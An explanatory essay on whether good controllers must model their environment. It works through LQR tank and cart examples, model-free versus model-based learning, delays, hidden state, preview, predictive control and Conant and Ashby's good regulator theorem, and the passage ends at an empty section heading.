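Another way to solve the equation is to put p = 1 into the right-hand side and keep feeding the result back in. This gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and so on, and each round adds one step to the horizon. The matching gains are 0.5, 0.6, 0.615 and 0.618. The earlier figures for horizons of one, two and three steps came from this calculation.

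If the level starts 1 cm too high, the optimal controller removes 0.618 litres, then 0.236, then 0.090, and the total penalty is 1.618. The myopic controller minimises only u² + (x + u)², which gives the rule u = −0.5x and a total of 1.667, about 3% more. (The totals of 0.618 and 0.667 given earlier for these two controllers left out the penalty on the starting deviation.)

No other kind of controller can outperform the 1.618 multiplier. Li and Xie (2026) point out in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator* that a fixed linear rule is optimal even among nonlinear rules that use the whole history. Palan, McCauley and colleagues (2020) note in *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* that the best gain does not depend on the size of random disturbances, provided that they average zero and are unpredictable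 from what came before. So a controller with a perfect model of the tank and unlimited time to simulate it would choose the same action as the multiplier.

### Where the model went

The myopic and optimal controllers each consist of a level sensor, a multiplier and a pump, and moving a dial from 0.5 to 0.618 turns the myopic one into the optimal one.

To find 0.618, the designer needed to know that the level stays constant when the pump is off, that a litre raises it by 1 cm, and that r is 1. The finished controller contains none of these facts and doesn't need the calculation to run.

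We can check this with the earlier test for a transition model, by changing how the environment responds. The controller's gain stays at 0.618 in each of the following cases. If someone connects the controller to a tank with half the floor area, so that b = 2, the best gain is 0.414, which gives a total penalty of 1.21 from a deviation of 1 cm. The controller instead overshoots slightly at every step, and its total penalty is 1.46. If b is above 3.24, each correction overshoots by more than the deviation it was correcting, and the level swings more and more widely. If someone wires the pump backwards, so that b = −1, the deviation grows by 62% per step.

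### Value functions

The formula p·x² is the value function of this problem. For each state, it gives the total penalty to expect from there on, assuming that the controller acts optimally. It makes long simulations unnecessary. The myopic controller minimises

u² + (x + u)²

and gets a gain of 0.5. If it minimises

u² + 1.618·(x + u)²

instead, it gets a gain of 0.618. It still looks only one step ahead, but it now acts exactly like a controller with an infinite horizon. Of the weight of 1.618 on the next squared deviation, 1 is for that deviation itself and 0.618 is for everything that follows from it.

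*Some Remarks on Regulator Theorems No One Asked For*, an online essay, draws the conclusion that a good value function is what matters and that a model of the environment "does not seem so important". This is right about the long-range part of the problem. But the one-step minimiser above still uses b, because it has to work out where each action would take the level. To avoid that, a controller can store the value of each action in each state, which reinforcement learning researchers call a Q-function. For the tank it is

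2.618x² + 3.236xu + 2.618u²

For any level x, the controller picks the u that makes this smallest, which is again −0.618x, without predicting the next level.

A Q-function doesn't necessarily take less space to store than a model. When the states are discrete, a full table of transition probabilities takes far more space than a table of action values. But Tu and Recht (2018) observe in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator* that in linear quadratic problems, a model and a Q-function take similar amounts of space. For the tank, the Q-function has three coefficients, while a linear transition model has two: the share of the deviation that persists by itself (here 1) and b.

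### What can be read off a single gain

Suppose an engineer opens an unlabelled controller, finds the number 0.618, and knows that the controller is optimal for its tank. Can the engineer work out what the tank is like, or how much its owner minds pumping? Rearranging the equations above shows that a gain of 0.618 is optimal whenever

r = (1 − 0.618·b) / 0.382

so there is a whole family of answers.

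| Rise per litre, b | Penalty on pumping, r | Optimal gain | Total penalty from 1 cm, p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.81 | 0.618 | 3.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.618 | 1.62 |
| 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.618 | 1.08 |

The controller could belong to a wide tank whose owner wants to spare the pump, or to a narrow tank whose owner hardly cares about sparing it. The gain depends on both the environment and the owner's preferences, and one number is not enough to separate them. The engineer can learn only that b is positive and no greater than 1.618. With a larger b, the controller would overshoot, which is never optimal here.

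The engineer could settle the matter by watching how far each litre moves the level in the running tank. A stored value function would also help. In this example b = 1/(0.618·p), so a controller that contained both the gain 0.618 and the value p = 3.24 could only be meant for the tank with b = 0.5. This assumes the engineer already knows that the level stays put by itself and that the squared deviation has a weight of 1. An agent that can pursue many goals may reveal more about its environment than one with a single fixed gain, as a later section discusses.

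In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, Kalman (1964) posed the problem of finding every objective for which a given control law is optimal. He assumed that the environment was known, and gave a complete analysis for linear systems with one control input. For the tank, knowing b is enough to find r, but with more variables, knowing the environment may not be enough to find the objective. Palan and colleagues point out that even when the environment is known, many quadratic objectives can lead to the same gains, and these are not just constant multiples of one another. This makes it hard to infer preferences from behaviour. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) mentions biology as one field of application, because living things are commonly hypothesised to act to optimise something.

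Still, knowing that a gain is optimal for some objective can be useful. Palan and colleagues had a program imitate an expert controller from a few noisy demonstrations in a known environment. When the program only fitted a gain to the data, that gain sometimes made the system unstable. When they also required the gain to be optimal for some quadratic objective, this never happened in their test on random systems with four state variables and two inputs. The requirement rules out many bad gains, although it doesn't identify the expert's objective.

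### Finding the gain by trial

So far, a designer with a model has always chosen the gain. But a program can find the same gain by trial and error, without estimating b. Researchers call such methods model-free.

Suppose a program starts with a gain of 0.5. It runs the tank from a deviation of 1 cm with a gain of 0.4, then again with 0.6, and adds up the penalties for each run. The totals are 1.81 and 1.62, so the higher gain is better, and the program raises its gain in proportion to the difference. With a suitable step size, repeating this moves the gain from 0.5 to 0.597, then 0.614, then 0.619. It settles near 0.6225, which is slightly too high because the test gains are 0.2 apart and the total penalty rises more steeply below the best gain than above it. Using test gains that are closer together reduces this error.

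*Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that a method of this kind works for linear systems with any number of variables, where the gain is a table of numbers. The program makes random changes to the whole table, runs each altered controller for a limited time, and uses the resulting penalties to estimate which direction of change would lower the total fastest. It then takes a small step in that direction and repeats. With high probability, it gets within any chosen distance of the optimum, and the number of trials grows at most polynomially with the required accuracy and the properties of the system.

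The proof works because the total is close to its lowest possible value wherever its slope is close to zero, so it has no false minima. This result isn't obvious, because the set of gain tables that keep the system stable may not be convex. With three or more state variables, two tables can each keep the system stable while their average makes it unstable.

However, the program must start with a gain that already stabilises the system, because otherwise the total penalty is infinite and comparing trials is useless. For the tank with b = 1, any gain between 0 and 2 works. For an unstable machine with many variables, finding such a gain may take some knowledge of the machine, so the designer might still need a model at this step. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) presents a different model-free algorithm that does not need a stabilising gain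 to start.

The program also needs someone to define the penalties, and it needs the tank, or a simulator of one, for its trials. The tank's responses replace the designer's knowledge of b. After learning, the program can discard the records of the trials, just as the designer could discard the calculation.

### What it costs to do without a model

Learning this way usually takes more data. An alternative is to record how the system responds to random actions, fit a transition model to that data, and compute the gain as though the model were exact. Tu and Recht compared this with a policy gradient method that adds random noise to its actions and adjusts the gain to make actions more like those that were followed by lower penalties. They chose a simple family of problems, with no penalty on effort, in which the policy gradient method is certain to reach the optimum eventually.

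Their results give how far each method remains from the optimum after a large number N of trial runs, each T steps long, in a system with n state variables and d inputs. The last column gives an example for n = 10, d = 2 and T = 10, ignoring constant factors.

| Method | Excess penalty scales as | Runs needed, relative to fitting a model |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a transition model, then compute the gain | nd/N | 1 |
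| Policy gradient, with the exact advantage of each action supplied | nd²/N | 2 |
| Policy gradient, with the exact value function supplied | Tdn²/N | 100 |
| Policy gradient with no such help | T²dn³/N | 10,000 |

The "advantage" of an action is how much better or worse it is than what the current policy would do. Policy gradient methods use advantages or value functions to separate the effect of an action from luck. In the second and third rows, Tu and Recht assumed that the program was given these functions exactly. In practice it would have to estimate them, since computing them requires knowledge of the environment. Even with the exact functions, the model-free method did worse than fitting a model. Tu and Recht also proved that, for this family, no method can improve on the scaling in the first row by more than a constant factor.

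The gap exists because the two methods use the same data differently. Each step of a run gives the model fitter a separate equation relating a state, an action and the next state. The unaided policy gradient method uses only sums of penalties, which mix the effect of one action with the effects of all later actions and with random disturbances.

Experiments support this. In a small example in *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), ten samples were enough to estimate the system to three digits and obtain a nearly optimal controller, while policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples. *From self-tuning regulators to reinforcement learning and back again* (2019) also found that the fitted-model controller did substantially better than several model-free methods.

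But some of the inefficiency comes from searching directly for a gain, not from lacking a transition model. In the ten-sample example, a third method, least-squares policy iteration, did about as well as fitting a model. It is model-free but learns a Q-function. On a harder linear quadratic problem in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning* (2018), however, fitting a model was orders of magnitude more efficient than either least-squares policy iteration or random search.

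Later work has greatly improved the theoretical guarantees for model-free learning. *Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Neshaei Moghaddam, Olshevsky and Gharesifard, 2024) reports that the number of trials Fazel and colleagues' original method needs grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable excess penalty. A tenfold improvement in accuracy would then take 10,000 times as many trials. With the paper's own method, the number grows as about 1/ε, so the same improvement would take ten times as many. Earlier methods had reached that rate by testing two different gains from exactly the same starting state, as in the tank example above, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a real machine. For random search, *Convergence and sample complexity of gradient methods for the model-free linear quadratic regulator problem* (2019) proves a rate of log(1/ε), so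 each tenfold improvement adds only a fixed number of trials.

Li and Xie's method also needs about 1/ε interactions, each a single step of the system rather than a whole run. It updates the gain after only a small number of interactions and, with high probability, keeps the system stable throughout. They argue that these early updates are the practical attraction of model-free learning, since a model-based method must collect a good deal of data before it can improve the policy at all. Model-free learning also avoids the risk, noted in *A model-free first-order method for linear quadratic regulator* (2022), that a badly fitted model can produce an unstable controller. That paper's method needs about 1/ε samples, the same dependence on ε as the best result it cites for fitting a model.

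These rates describe how the data requirement grows as ε shrinks, and they leave out constants that may be large. They also come from somewhat different versions of the problem. When the system has no random disturbances, a fixed number of well-chosen interactions identifies it exactly, as Li and Xie note, so the data needed to fit a model doesn't grow as ε shrinks. For the tank, adding a litre once and measuring how far the level rises is enough.

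### Is the gain itself a model?

A long online argument about control systems was about how to describe a device like the tank controller. The sceptic accepted that controllers can contain models and that designers use them, but denied that control requires the controller to have one. The sceptic defined a model as something whose parts correspond to properties of the thing modelled, and whose internal relationships correspond to physical relationships between those properties. A multiplier that turns a deviation into an action has no such correspondence, so the rule "multiply by 0.618" affects the tank without describing it.

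The sceptic's demonstration was a simulated six-legged robot that walked over hilly ground to pieces of food. It ran on 44 proportional controllers, had no information about the ground ahead, and modelled only its own geometry. People who watched it tended to think, wrongly, that it planned its route around the hills.

Some critics replied that the gain must carry information about the environment. Most possible gains would work badly or not at all, so an engineer, or evolution, must have used evidence about the environment to select a good one. One critic proposed that a controller has a model whenever there is mutual information between it and its environment.

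The tank example partly supports this reply. Suppose a factory makes controllers for two kinds of tank in equal numbers, with b = 0.5 and b = 1, and r is always 1. The optimal gains are 0.781 and 0.618, so the gain reveals which tank the controller is for, and the mutual information is one bit. If the owners of the wide tanks (b = 0.5) also mind pumping more, with r = 1.81, every controller has a gain of 0.618 and the mutual information is zero. Yet a controller with a gain of 0.618 is the same device in both cases. The mutual information depends on which tanks and owners the controller might have been made for, so we cannot find it by examining one controller alone. Good performance doesn't guarantee much information either, because with b = r = 1 any gain from 0.5 to 0.75 gives a total within about 3% of the lowest possible.

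Another critic pointed out that in a linear quadratic problem, an ideal reasoner with a complete model of the environment would take exactly the same actions as the simple linear controller, and asked in what sense only one of them has a model. The two may still act the same after the tank is swapped for one where b is not 1. A reasoner that was completely certain that b = 1 would never revise that belief, so it would keep removing 0.618 litres per centimetre from the new tank, just as the controller would.

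Editing the two controllers shows how they differ. The reasoner stores b and r separately. If we change its b from 1 to 2, it recalculates its gain as 0.414, and its predictions of the water level change too. If we instead change its r from 1 to 3.41, the gain is also 0.414, but its predictions of a litre's effect stay the same. In the multiplier, we can only change the gain itself from 0.618 to 0.414. Nothing in the device determines whether that change represents a new estimate of a litre's effect or a larger penalty on pumping, and it makes no predictions that could distinguish the two.

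The sceptic is therefore right that the multiplier has no transition model and no model that it queries. It also has no state estimate, and needs none because the sensor already measures everything relevant about the tank. The critics are right that, without luck, the designer needs a model or trials to find a good gain. They are also right that gains and environments are often correlated across a population of controllers. This correlation is a "model" only in a weak sense, like the correlation between a thermometer's reading and the temperature. Unlike the reading, the gain is fixed, so it reflects the conditions for which someone chose it, not the present state of the tank.

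## When does good long-run control depend on prediction?

The tank controller needed only one number because its task was easy. The sensor showed everything relevant about the tank, the pump acted at once, the setpoint never changed, and the pump could deliver any amount. Few real tasks meet all four conditions. Removing them one at a time shows when a controller has to predict, and how much of a model it needs.

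### Delay

Suppose a long pipe connects the pump to the tank, so that each action takes effect two steps later than before:

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t−2)

A litre still raises the level by 1 cm, and the penalty at each step is still x² + u². At the start of the table, the level is 1 cm too high and any earlier pumping has already taken effect.

| Step | Deviation with u = −0.618x | Deviation if the controller counts pending actions |
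|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| 4 | −0.24 | 0.15 |
| 5 | −0.85 | 0.06 |
| 6 | −1.09 | 0.02 |
| 11 | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| 16 | −1.10 | 0.00 |

The rule that was optimal without the delay now makes the level swing up and down indefinitely, with a period of ten steps. The controller removes 0.618 litres three times before the first removal shows in the reading, a total of 1.85 litres for an excess of 1 cm. With a delay of k steps, the swings die out only if the gain is below 2cos(kπ/(2k+1)) (Matsunaga, 1999, *The asymptotic stability of $x_{n+1}-x_{n}+Ax_{n-k}=0$*). This limit is 0.618 for k = 2, which equals the old gain, and 0.149 for k = 10.

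The remedy is to count the actions that are still on their way. Two steps from now the level will be x(t) + u(t−2) + u(t−1), and that is the level on which the new action will land. So the controller should use

u(t) = −0.618 × [x(t) + u(t−2) + u(t−1)]

The old gain works again, and the total penalty of 3.62 is the lowest possible, because the delayed problem is the original one shifted by two steps.

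A controller can also cope with the delay by correcting less strongly. If it has no memory of its past actions, its best fixed gain is about 0.265, which gives a total of 4.18, or 16% more than with prediction. No controller can affect the first three deviations, which contribute 3 to both totals. Over the remaining deviations, the memoryless controller's total is nearly twice as large (1.18 against 0.62). So a controller can keep this tank stable without prediction, but it needs prediction to perform best.

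The sum in the brackets can be seen as a model because it predicts the tank's state when the action takes effect. Mirkin (2024), in *Time Delays in Control Systems*, derives the general version of this formula and describes it as such a prediction, but also as "merely a static state feedback". The second description fits because the full state of the delayed tank includes the pumping that has yet to take effect. The controller has a record of that pumping because it issued the commands, so it is again multiplying a fully known state by fixed numbers.

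In the terms used earlier, the two stored actions are a state estimate. The same reading leads to different actions after different histories, as it should. The controller doesn't query a model, since it never compares possible actions. Whether it has a transition model is less clear, but it certainly contains more information about the tank than the single gain did. That gain could not distinguish a tank where a litre raises the level by 1 cm from one where it raises it by 0.5 cm and the owner minds pumping more. With the delay, these two tanks need different controllers:

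- 1 cm per litre: u(t) = −0.618x(t) − 0.618u(t−2) − 0.618u(t−1)
- 0.5 cm per litre: u(t) = −0.618x(t) − 0.309u(t−2) − 0.309u(t−1)

An engineer who knew that one of these controllers was optimal could divide one of its coefficients by another to find how much a litre changes the level. If the level also leaked away in proportion to its deviation, the engineer could work out the leakage rate from the three coefficients too. So the optimal controller for the delayed tank must contain the numbers of a transition model, even if no part of it simulates the tank.

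In 1957, Otto Smith proposed a general method for such problems, now called the Smith predictor. The controller runs two simulations of the plant, one with the delay and one without. It adds the difference between them to the measurement, which gives an estimate of what the sensor would read if there were no delay. An ordinary controller then acts on this estimate, and the designer can tune it as though the delay didn't exist. For the tank, the difference between the simulations is exactly the sum of the two pending actions. The original design fails for most unstable plants, as Mirkin explains, though later versions handle them.

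Raskin and Mirkin (2003), in *State-space parametrization of all stabilizing dead-time controllers*, show that every controller that stabilises a loop with a single delay can be written as a state observer, a predictor and a feedback rule. This doesn't imply that every such controller physically contains a predictor. For example, a controller that only multiplies its input by a small constant can stabilise the delayed tank, and it stores nothing.

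The Smith predictor also helps less in practice than its reputation suggests. Grimholt and Skogestad, in *Should we forget the Smith Predictor?*, computed the best settings for three kinds of controller on four simulated processes, requiring all of them to tolerate modelling errors equally well by a standard measure. They scored each controller on its accumulated absolute deviation after sudden disturbances. The table gives the improvement over a proportional-integral (PI) controller, to which PID adds a derivative term.

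| Process | Smith predictor | PID |
|---|---|---|
| Pure delay | 11% | 0% |
| Response time equal to the delay | 23% | 27% |
| Response time 8 times the delay | 17% | 33% |
| Response time 20 times the delay | −8% | 35% |

PID outperformed the Smith predictor on every process except the pure delay, even though it doesn't simulate the plant and its derivative term provides only a crude forecast. The Smith predictor was also much more sensitive to errors in the assumed delay. In one example, a tightly tuned predictor designed for a delay of 1 second became unstable if the true delay was between 0.34 and 0.55 seconds or between 1.48 and 1.85 seconds. A PID controller becomes unstable only if the delay is longer than expected. Grimholt and Skogestad recommend forgetting the Smith predictor. However, they tested only simple processes with a single input and output, and compared the Smith predictor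 only with well-tuned alternatives.

A more accurate forecast does not guarantee better control. In an example from Normey-Rico and Camacho's *Prediction for Control*, a PI controller with a deliberately non-optimal Smith predictor outperformed two controllers that used optimal predictors.

### Hidden state

A delayed action is hidden from the sensor, but the controller has a record of it. Other hidden conditions have to be inferred. Consider a cart on a frictionless track, with a sensor that measures only its position x. Each second the cart moves by its velocity v, and the controller's push u is added to that velocity:

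x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) + u(t)

The goal is to bring the cart to rest at x = 0. No rule of the form u = −k·x can do this. If k is positive, the cart swings back and forth more and more widely, and if k is negative, it runs away. A cart standing still at 1 m needs a different push from one moving quickly past the same point, but the sensor gives the same reading for both.

If the velocity is known, the task is easy. The rule u = −0.25x − v takes a cart from rest at 1 m to 0.75 m after two seconds, 0.5 m after three and 0.31 m after four. The controller can work out the velocity by storing its last reading and its last push:

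v(t) = x(t) − x(t−1) + u(t−1)

The first two terms give the velocity one second ago, and the last adds the effect of the push. The controller needs some memory here, even for stability, but it doesn't need an accurate model. An ordinary proportional controller with a derivative term, u = −0.05x(t) − 0.4[x(t) − x(t−1)], stores only the last reading and also brings the cart to rest, though more slowly.

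When sensors are noisy, subtracting one reading from another magnifies the noise, so the controller needs a better way to combine old and new evidence. The Kalman filter does this by correcting a prediction with each new reading. In the original tank, without delay, random inflows and outflows might change the level by about 1 cm per step (a variance of 1), with sensor errors equally large. At each step, the filter then moves its estimate 0.618 of the way from its prediction to the reading, and the controller applies u = −0.618 × estimate. The two gains are equal because they come from the same Riccati equation, with sensor noise taking the place of the penalty on pumping.

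A designer can find the two gains independently. The control gain is the one that would be best if the sensor were perfect, and the filter gain doesn't depend on the penalties. A higher penalty on pumping therefore changes only the control gain, and a worse sensor changes only the filter gain. Bernhardsson and Åström call the underlying idea the certainty equivalence principle in *Control System Design*. The combination is optimal for linear systems with quadratic penalties and Gaussian noise, and engineers call it linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) control.

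This separation gives the model a definite place. The filter contains the facts about the tank, in a form that someone could find and check, and contains nothing about what the owner wants. But the finished device doesn't have to preserve the separation. For this tank, the filter and the gain together reduce to

u(t) = 0.146u(t−1) − 0.382 × reading

which produces exactly the same actions. The state estimate is still there, since the action is always −0.618 times it. The separate step that predicted the level has disappeared into the coefficients.

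For the tank, the average penalty per step is 2.24 with the filter and 2.62 when the controller applies a gain of 0.618 directly to the noisy readings. Reducing that gain to 0.41 lowers the penalty to 2.26, within about 1% of the optimum, without using any memory. So when noise is the only problem, keeping an estimate improves this controller very little. The cart needed an estimate because its sensor did not measure one of the variables.

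Relying on an estimate can also make a controller fragile. According to Bernhardsson and Åström, a continuous-time linear quadratic controller that measures the full state is guaranteed to remain stable even if its actions have only half, or many times, the expected effect. Doyle (1978) found in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no such guarantee remains when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

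Doyle proved this with an unstable two-variable system in which the sensor measures only one variable. For every choice of penalties and noise levels in his example, the controlled system becomes unstable if the control is 6.25% stronger than the model assumes. For some choices, an arbitrarily small error is enough. A filter has to account for the controller's own actions when it infers the unmeasured variable, so an error in the model of their effects corrupts the estimate used to choose the next action.

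The proof rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't show that all such controllers are fragile. Doyle advised designers to test each one, and suggested designing the filter as if there were extra disturbances. This works in his example if the designer assumes a very large disturbance that enters at the same place as the control. The filter then relies less on its model and more on the sensor. Bernhardsson and Åström list spacecraft and aircraft among the uses of LQG, and note that good models are often available for these uses.

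### Targets and disturbances known in advance

Information about the future helped in the example of cooling a room before a party. For the tank, we can calculate exactly how much it helps. Suppose the setpoint will rise by 1 cm at a known time and then stay there. The table gives the lowest total penalty for different amounts of warning, which engineers call preview.

| Preview | Total penalty |
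|---|---|
| None | 1.618 |
| 1 step | 0.618 |
| 2 steps | 0.472 |
| Unlimited | 0.447 |

A single step of warning gives 85% of the possible benefit. To use it, the controller only has to replace the current setpoint in its usual rule with the next one. With unlimited preview, the best controller steers towards a weighted average of all future setpoints, with weights of 62%, 24%, 9% and so on, which the designer can calculate beforehand. The controller must be given the schedule of setpoints, but it doesn't have to simulate anything.

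Schäfer, Rehrl and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive RL for Continuous Trajectory Tracking*, found much the same with a physical machine. They used reinforcement learning to train neural networks to make the Quanser Aero 2, a rotor-driven laboratory rig, follow a changing target angle. The basic network received the current angle, its rate of change and the current target. Other versions also received future targets, the target's rate of change, or both. They evaluated ten simulation runs for each version, then ran the trained controllers on the real rig without further training. The figures are average tracking errors on the real rig.

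| Future targets supplied | Without target's rate of change | With target's rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.34° | 1.23° |
| One, 0.1 seconds ahead | 2.09° | 1.43° |
| One, 1 second ahead | 1.11° | 1.14° |
| Four, up to 2 seconds ahead | 1.21° | 1.11° |

Providing one target a second ahead cut the error by more than half, and providing four targets did no better. A target only a tenth of a second ahead was of little use, so the benefit depends on how far ahead the information reaches compared with how fast the machine responds. Preview doesn't deserve all the credit, though, because a network that received only the present target and its rate of change already reached 1.23° (top right figure). The target moved smoothly enough for its present motion to provide most of the information a preview would. Differences of a few hundredths of a degree between the better versions probably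 mean nothing.

All these networks map their inputs directly to an action, without searching through possible plans. Here, a reactive controller with the right inputs got most of the benefit of looking ahead. A later section discusses whether such networks form models internally during training.

### Limits on actions and states

Limits on the controller's actions can make the present action depend on events much further in the future. Suppose the cart starts at rest 100 m from a buffer, which it must reach but not hit, and each push can change its velocity by at most 1 m/s. The earlier rule, u = −0.25x − v, now produces pushes larger than the motor can deliver. If the controller applies the strongest available push whenever that happens, the cart accelerates for too long and would end up 35 m beyond the buffer.

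The fastest safe plan is to accelerate for ten seconds and then brake at full power. When braking starts, the cart is 55 m away and moving at 10 m/s, and it needs 10 + 9 + … + 1 = 55 m to stop. If it accelerates for one more second, it is 45 m away and moving at 11 m/s, so it needs 66 m and can no longer stop in time. No sensor could detect anything wrong at that point. A controller that checked only the next five seconds would also miss the problem, because under full braking the cart travels exactly 45 m in that time.

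Model predictive control handles such problems by simulating sequences of actions, rejecting any that break a limit, and choosing the one with the lowest total penalty from the rest. The controller carries out only the first action before it measures and plans again, so if a gust of wind pushes the cart, the next plan starts from wherever the cart has ended up.

A designer could again do the work in advance. For the cart, the rule "brake when speed × (speed + 1) / 2 reaches the remaining distance" gives the same result without simulation. The rule still contains a prediction, but only of what full braking will do. Working out such a rule is practical for one cart and one buffer. If the limits, penalties and targets can change from day to day, the designer would need a separate rule for each combination, and letting the controller plan may be easier.

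Limits on states are generally harder to enforce than limits on actions. The University of Sheffield's *Predictive control*, a set of teaching materials on a simplified predictive method, explains that a few conditional statements are enough to enforce input limits. Output limits are harder because the controller has to check them over a long horizon.

The Neurothermostat, the learning thermostat of 1996, used predictive control to handle several of these difficulties at once. Its furnace could only be on or off, the house responded slowly, and nobody supplied a schedule of when the occupant would be home. In Mozer and colleagues' tests, it evaluated all 4,096 possible sequences of twelve on-off decisions over the next two hours, carried out the first decision, and repeated the search ten minutes later. A simple physical model predicted the temperature. A lookup table and a neural network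 together predicted whether anyone would be home. Even for highly irregular simulated schedules, their squared error was 26% lower than the error from assuming that occupancy would not change.

The tests used eight months of real records of when one resident left and returned home. Mozer and colleagues priced discomfort by assuming that a day in a house 5 °C too cold would make the resident lose either one or three hours of work. The table gives the average daily cost of energy and discomfort combined.

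| Policy | One hour lost | Three hours lost |
|---|---|---|
| Neurothermostat | $6.77 | $7.05 |
| Constant temperature | $7.85 | $7.85 |
| Warm only when someone is home | $7.49 | $8.66 |
| Fixed weekly timetable | $8.12 | $9.74 |

The Neurothermostat cost about 10% less than the best alternative in each column. But the house was simulated, and the thermostat used the simulator's own thermal model, so the results show the value of forecasting occupancy when the controller has a perfect thermal model of the house. The advantage would disappear if comfort mattered far more than energy, because a constant temperature would then be nearly optimal.

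How good does the model in a predictive controller have to be? Join, Delaleau and Fliess (2025), in *Model-Free Predictive Control*, tried almost the least that could work. Their controller assumes that

rate of change of the output = F + α × action

where α is a rough constant that the engineer chooses and F stands for everything else, including the plant's unknown dynamics and any disturbances. The controller keeps re-estimating F from the last few moments of data, plans as though F will stay constant, and soon plans again. In simulations of a chemical reactor and a pair of water tanks, it did only slightly worse than HEOL, a method from the same group that uses more knowledge of the plant. It reached its setpoints in the tanks even when their parameters were 20% off.

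"Model-free" here means that the engineer doesn't have to describe the plant. The controller still has a one-line transition model, with a state estimate, F, standing in for the rest. The comparison was with HEOL, not with conventional predictive control using a full model. Join and colleagues say that important questions about limits and stability remain open, and limits are the main reason for using predictive control. Still, their results suggest that frequent correction can make up for a lot of missing knowledge about the plant when the plan covers only a short time.

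Skogestad (2026), in *PID is the future of Advanced Control*, calls it an "academic myth" that handling limits requires model predictive control. He argues that predictive control needs a dynamic model of the whole process, which is expensive to build and maintain, and that its use in the process industry has grown much less than expected over 50 years. He proposes connecting simple PID controllers with selectors, which pass on the largest or smallest of several control signals. Each controller also needs a way to stop its integral term from growing while another controller is selected.

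One of his examples is a cow barn in Norway, with a fan and a heater, where the outdoor temperature ranges from 15 °C to −20 °C. The fan normally runs at half speed. If carbon dioxide reaches 1,000 parts per million, a selector speeds the fan up. If the barn cools to 5 °C, another selector slows it down. If there is too much carbon dioxide to slow the fan, the heater comes on at 4 °C. If the heater is at full power and the barn still cools to 0 °C, the fan slows anyway, and the carbon dioxide may rise to 3,000 parts per million. The complete system has six controllers and four selectors and makes no predictions.

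The barn doesn't need prediction because its air changes slowly and a controller can safely wait until a limit is reached before responding. The cart, however, must respond 55 m before it reaches its limit. Skogestad supports his case with worked examples and simulations rather than a measured comparison of costs. He accepts that predictive control may be better, and even simpler, for complex processes in which many inputs affect many outputs.

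## Does the good regulator theorem show that a good controller must model its environment?

The barn's controllers make no predictions, and the tank's best long-horizon controller is a single multiplier. If Conant and Ashby (1970) are right that, as their title puts it, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, then either these are not good controllers or they contain models. Conant and Ashby wrote that their theorem changes the status of model-making "from optional to compulsory". They concluded that a brain, so far as it is successful and efficient at keeping its owner alive, must learn by forming models of its environment.

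People still cite the theorem in this way. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of computational theories of the mind, accepts that regulation requires internal models and that a thermostat contains a model of room temperature "in the relevant sense". But Conant and Ashby proved a short result about random variables that is much weaker than their title.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

The theorem concerns a system's random state S, a regulator's action R, and an outcome Z that depends only on S and R. A regulator is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. In Conant and Ashby's example of a hunter shooting at a pheasant, S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits.

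Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible:

H(Z) = sum over all outcomes of p × log₂(1/p)

where p is the probability of each outcome. The entropy is zero if the outcome is always the same, and 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely. They preferred entropy to average squared deviation because it also works for outcomes that one can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a net.

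Suppose that a system has three equally likely states and the regulator has three actions, with these outcomes:

| State | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 |
| 2 | Z = 3 | Z = 1 | Z = 2 |
| 3 | Z = 2 | Z = 3 | Z = 1 |

A regulator that takes action A in state 1, B in state 2 and C in state 3 always gets Z = 1, so the entropy of Z is zero.

The main step of the proof is a lemma that an optimal regulator never randomises between actions that lead to different outcomes in the same state. Suppose the regulator tosses a coin between A and B in state 1, and otherwise follows the rule above. Z is then 1 with probability 5/6 and 2 with probability 1/6, so its entropy is 0.65 bits. The entropy falls to 0.41 bits if the regulator chooses A three times in four, and to zero if it always chooses A. In general, a regulator that divides its choices between two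 outcomes in the same state can do better, because moving probability from a less likely outcome to a more likely one always lowers the entropy.

The lemma still allows randomness that doesn't affect the outcome. If actions B and C both gave Z = 1 in state 3, a regulator could choose between them at random in that state and keep the entropy at zero. Conant and Ashby call such a regulator unnecessarily complex. The theorem says only that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state, so R is a function of S.

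Conant and Ashby call this function a model because the regulator's actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping". Virgo and colleagues point out that the word "every" in the title is too strong, since the theorem excludes optimal regulators that randomise unnecessarily. "Model" is a bigger overstatement, because a function of the state can be constant. If action A gave Z = 1 in all three states, the best regulator would always take action A. It would count as a model of the system, although nobody could learn anything about the state by watching it.

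In the table above, the best regulator's actions do reveal the state, but that is due to this particular table and is not guaranteed by the theorem. Even here, the regulator has no transition model. Its rule doesn't specify what would happen if it took action B in state 1, and the same rule would still be best if we swapped every 2 and 3 in the table.

Conant and Ashby knew that their definition of "model" was open to dispute. They wrote that "isomorphism", the mathematical term for sameness of structure, seemed to have as many possible definitions as "model", and that one might make almost any assertion true, including their title, by adjusting the definitions. They still thought they had found one case worth stating.

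### What the theorem leaves out

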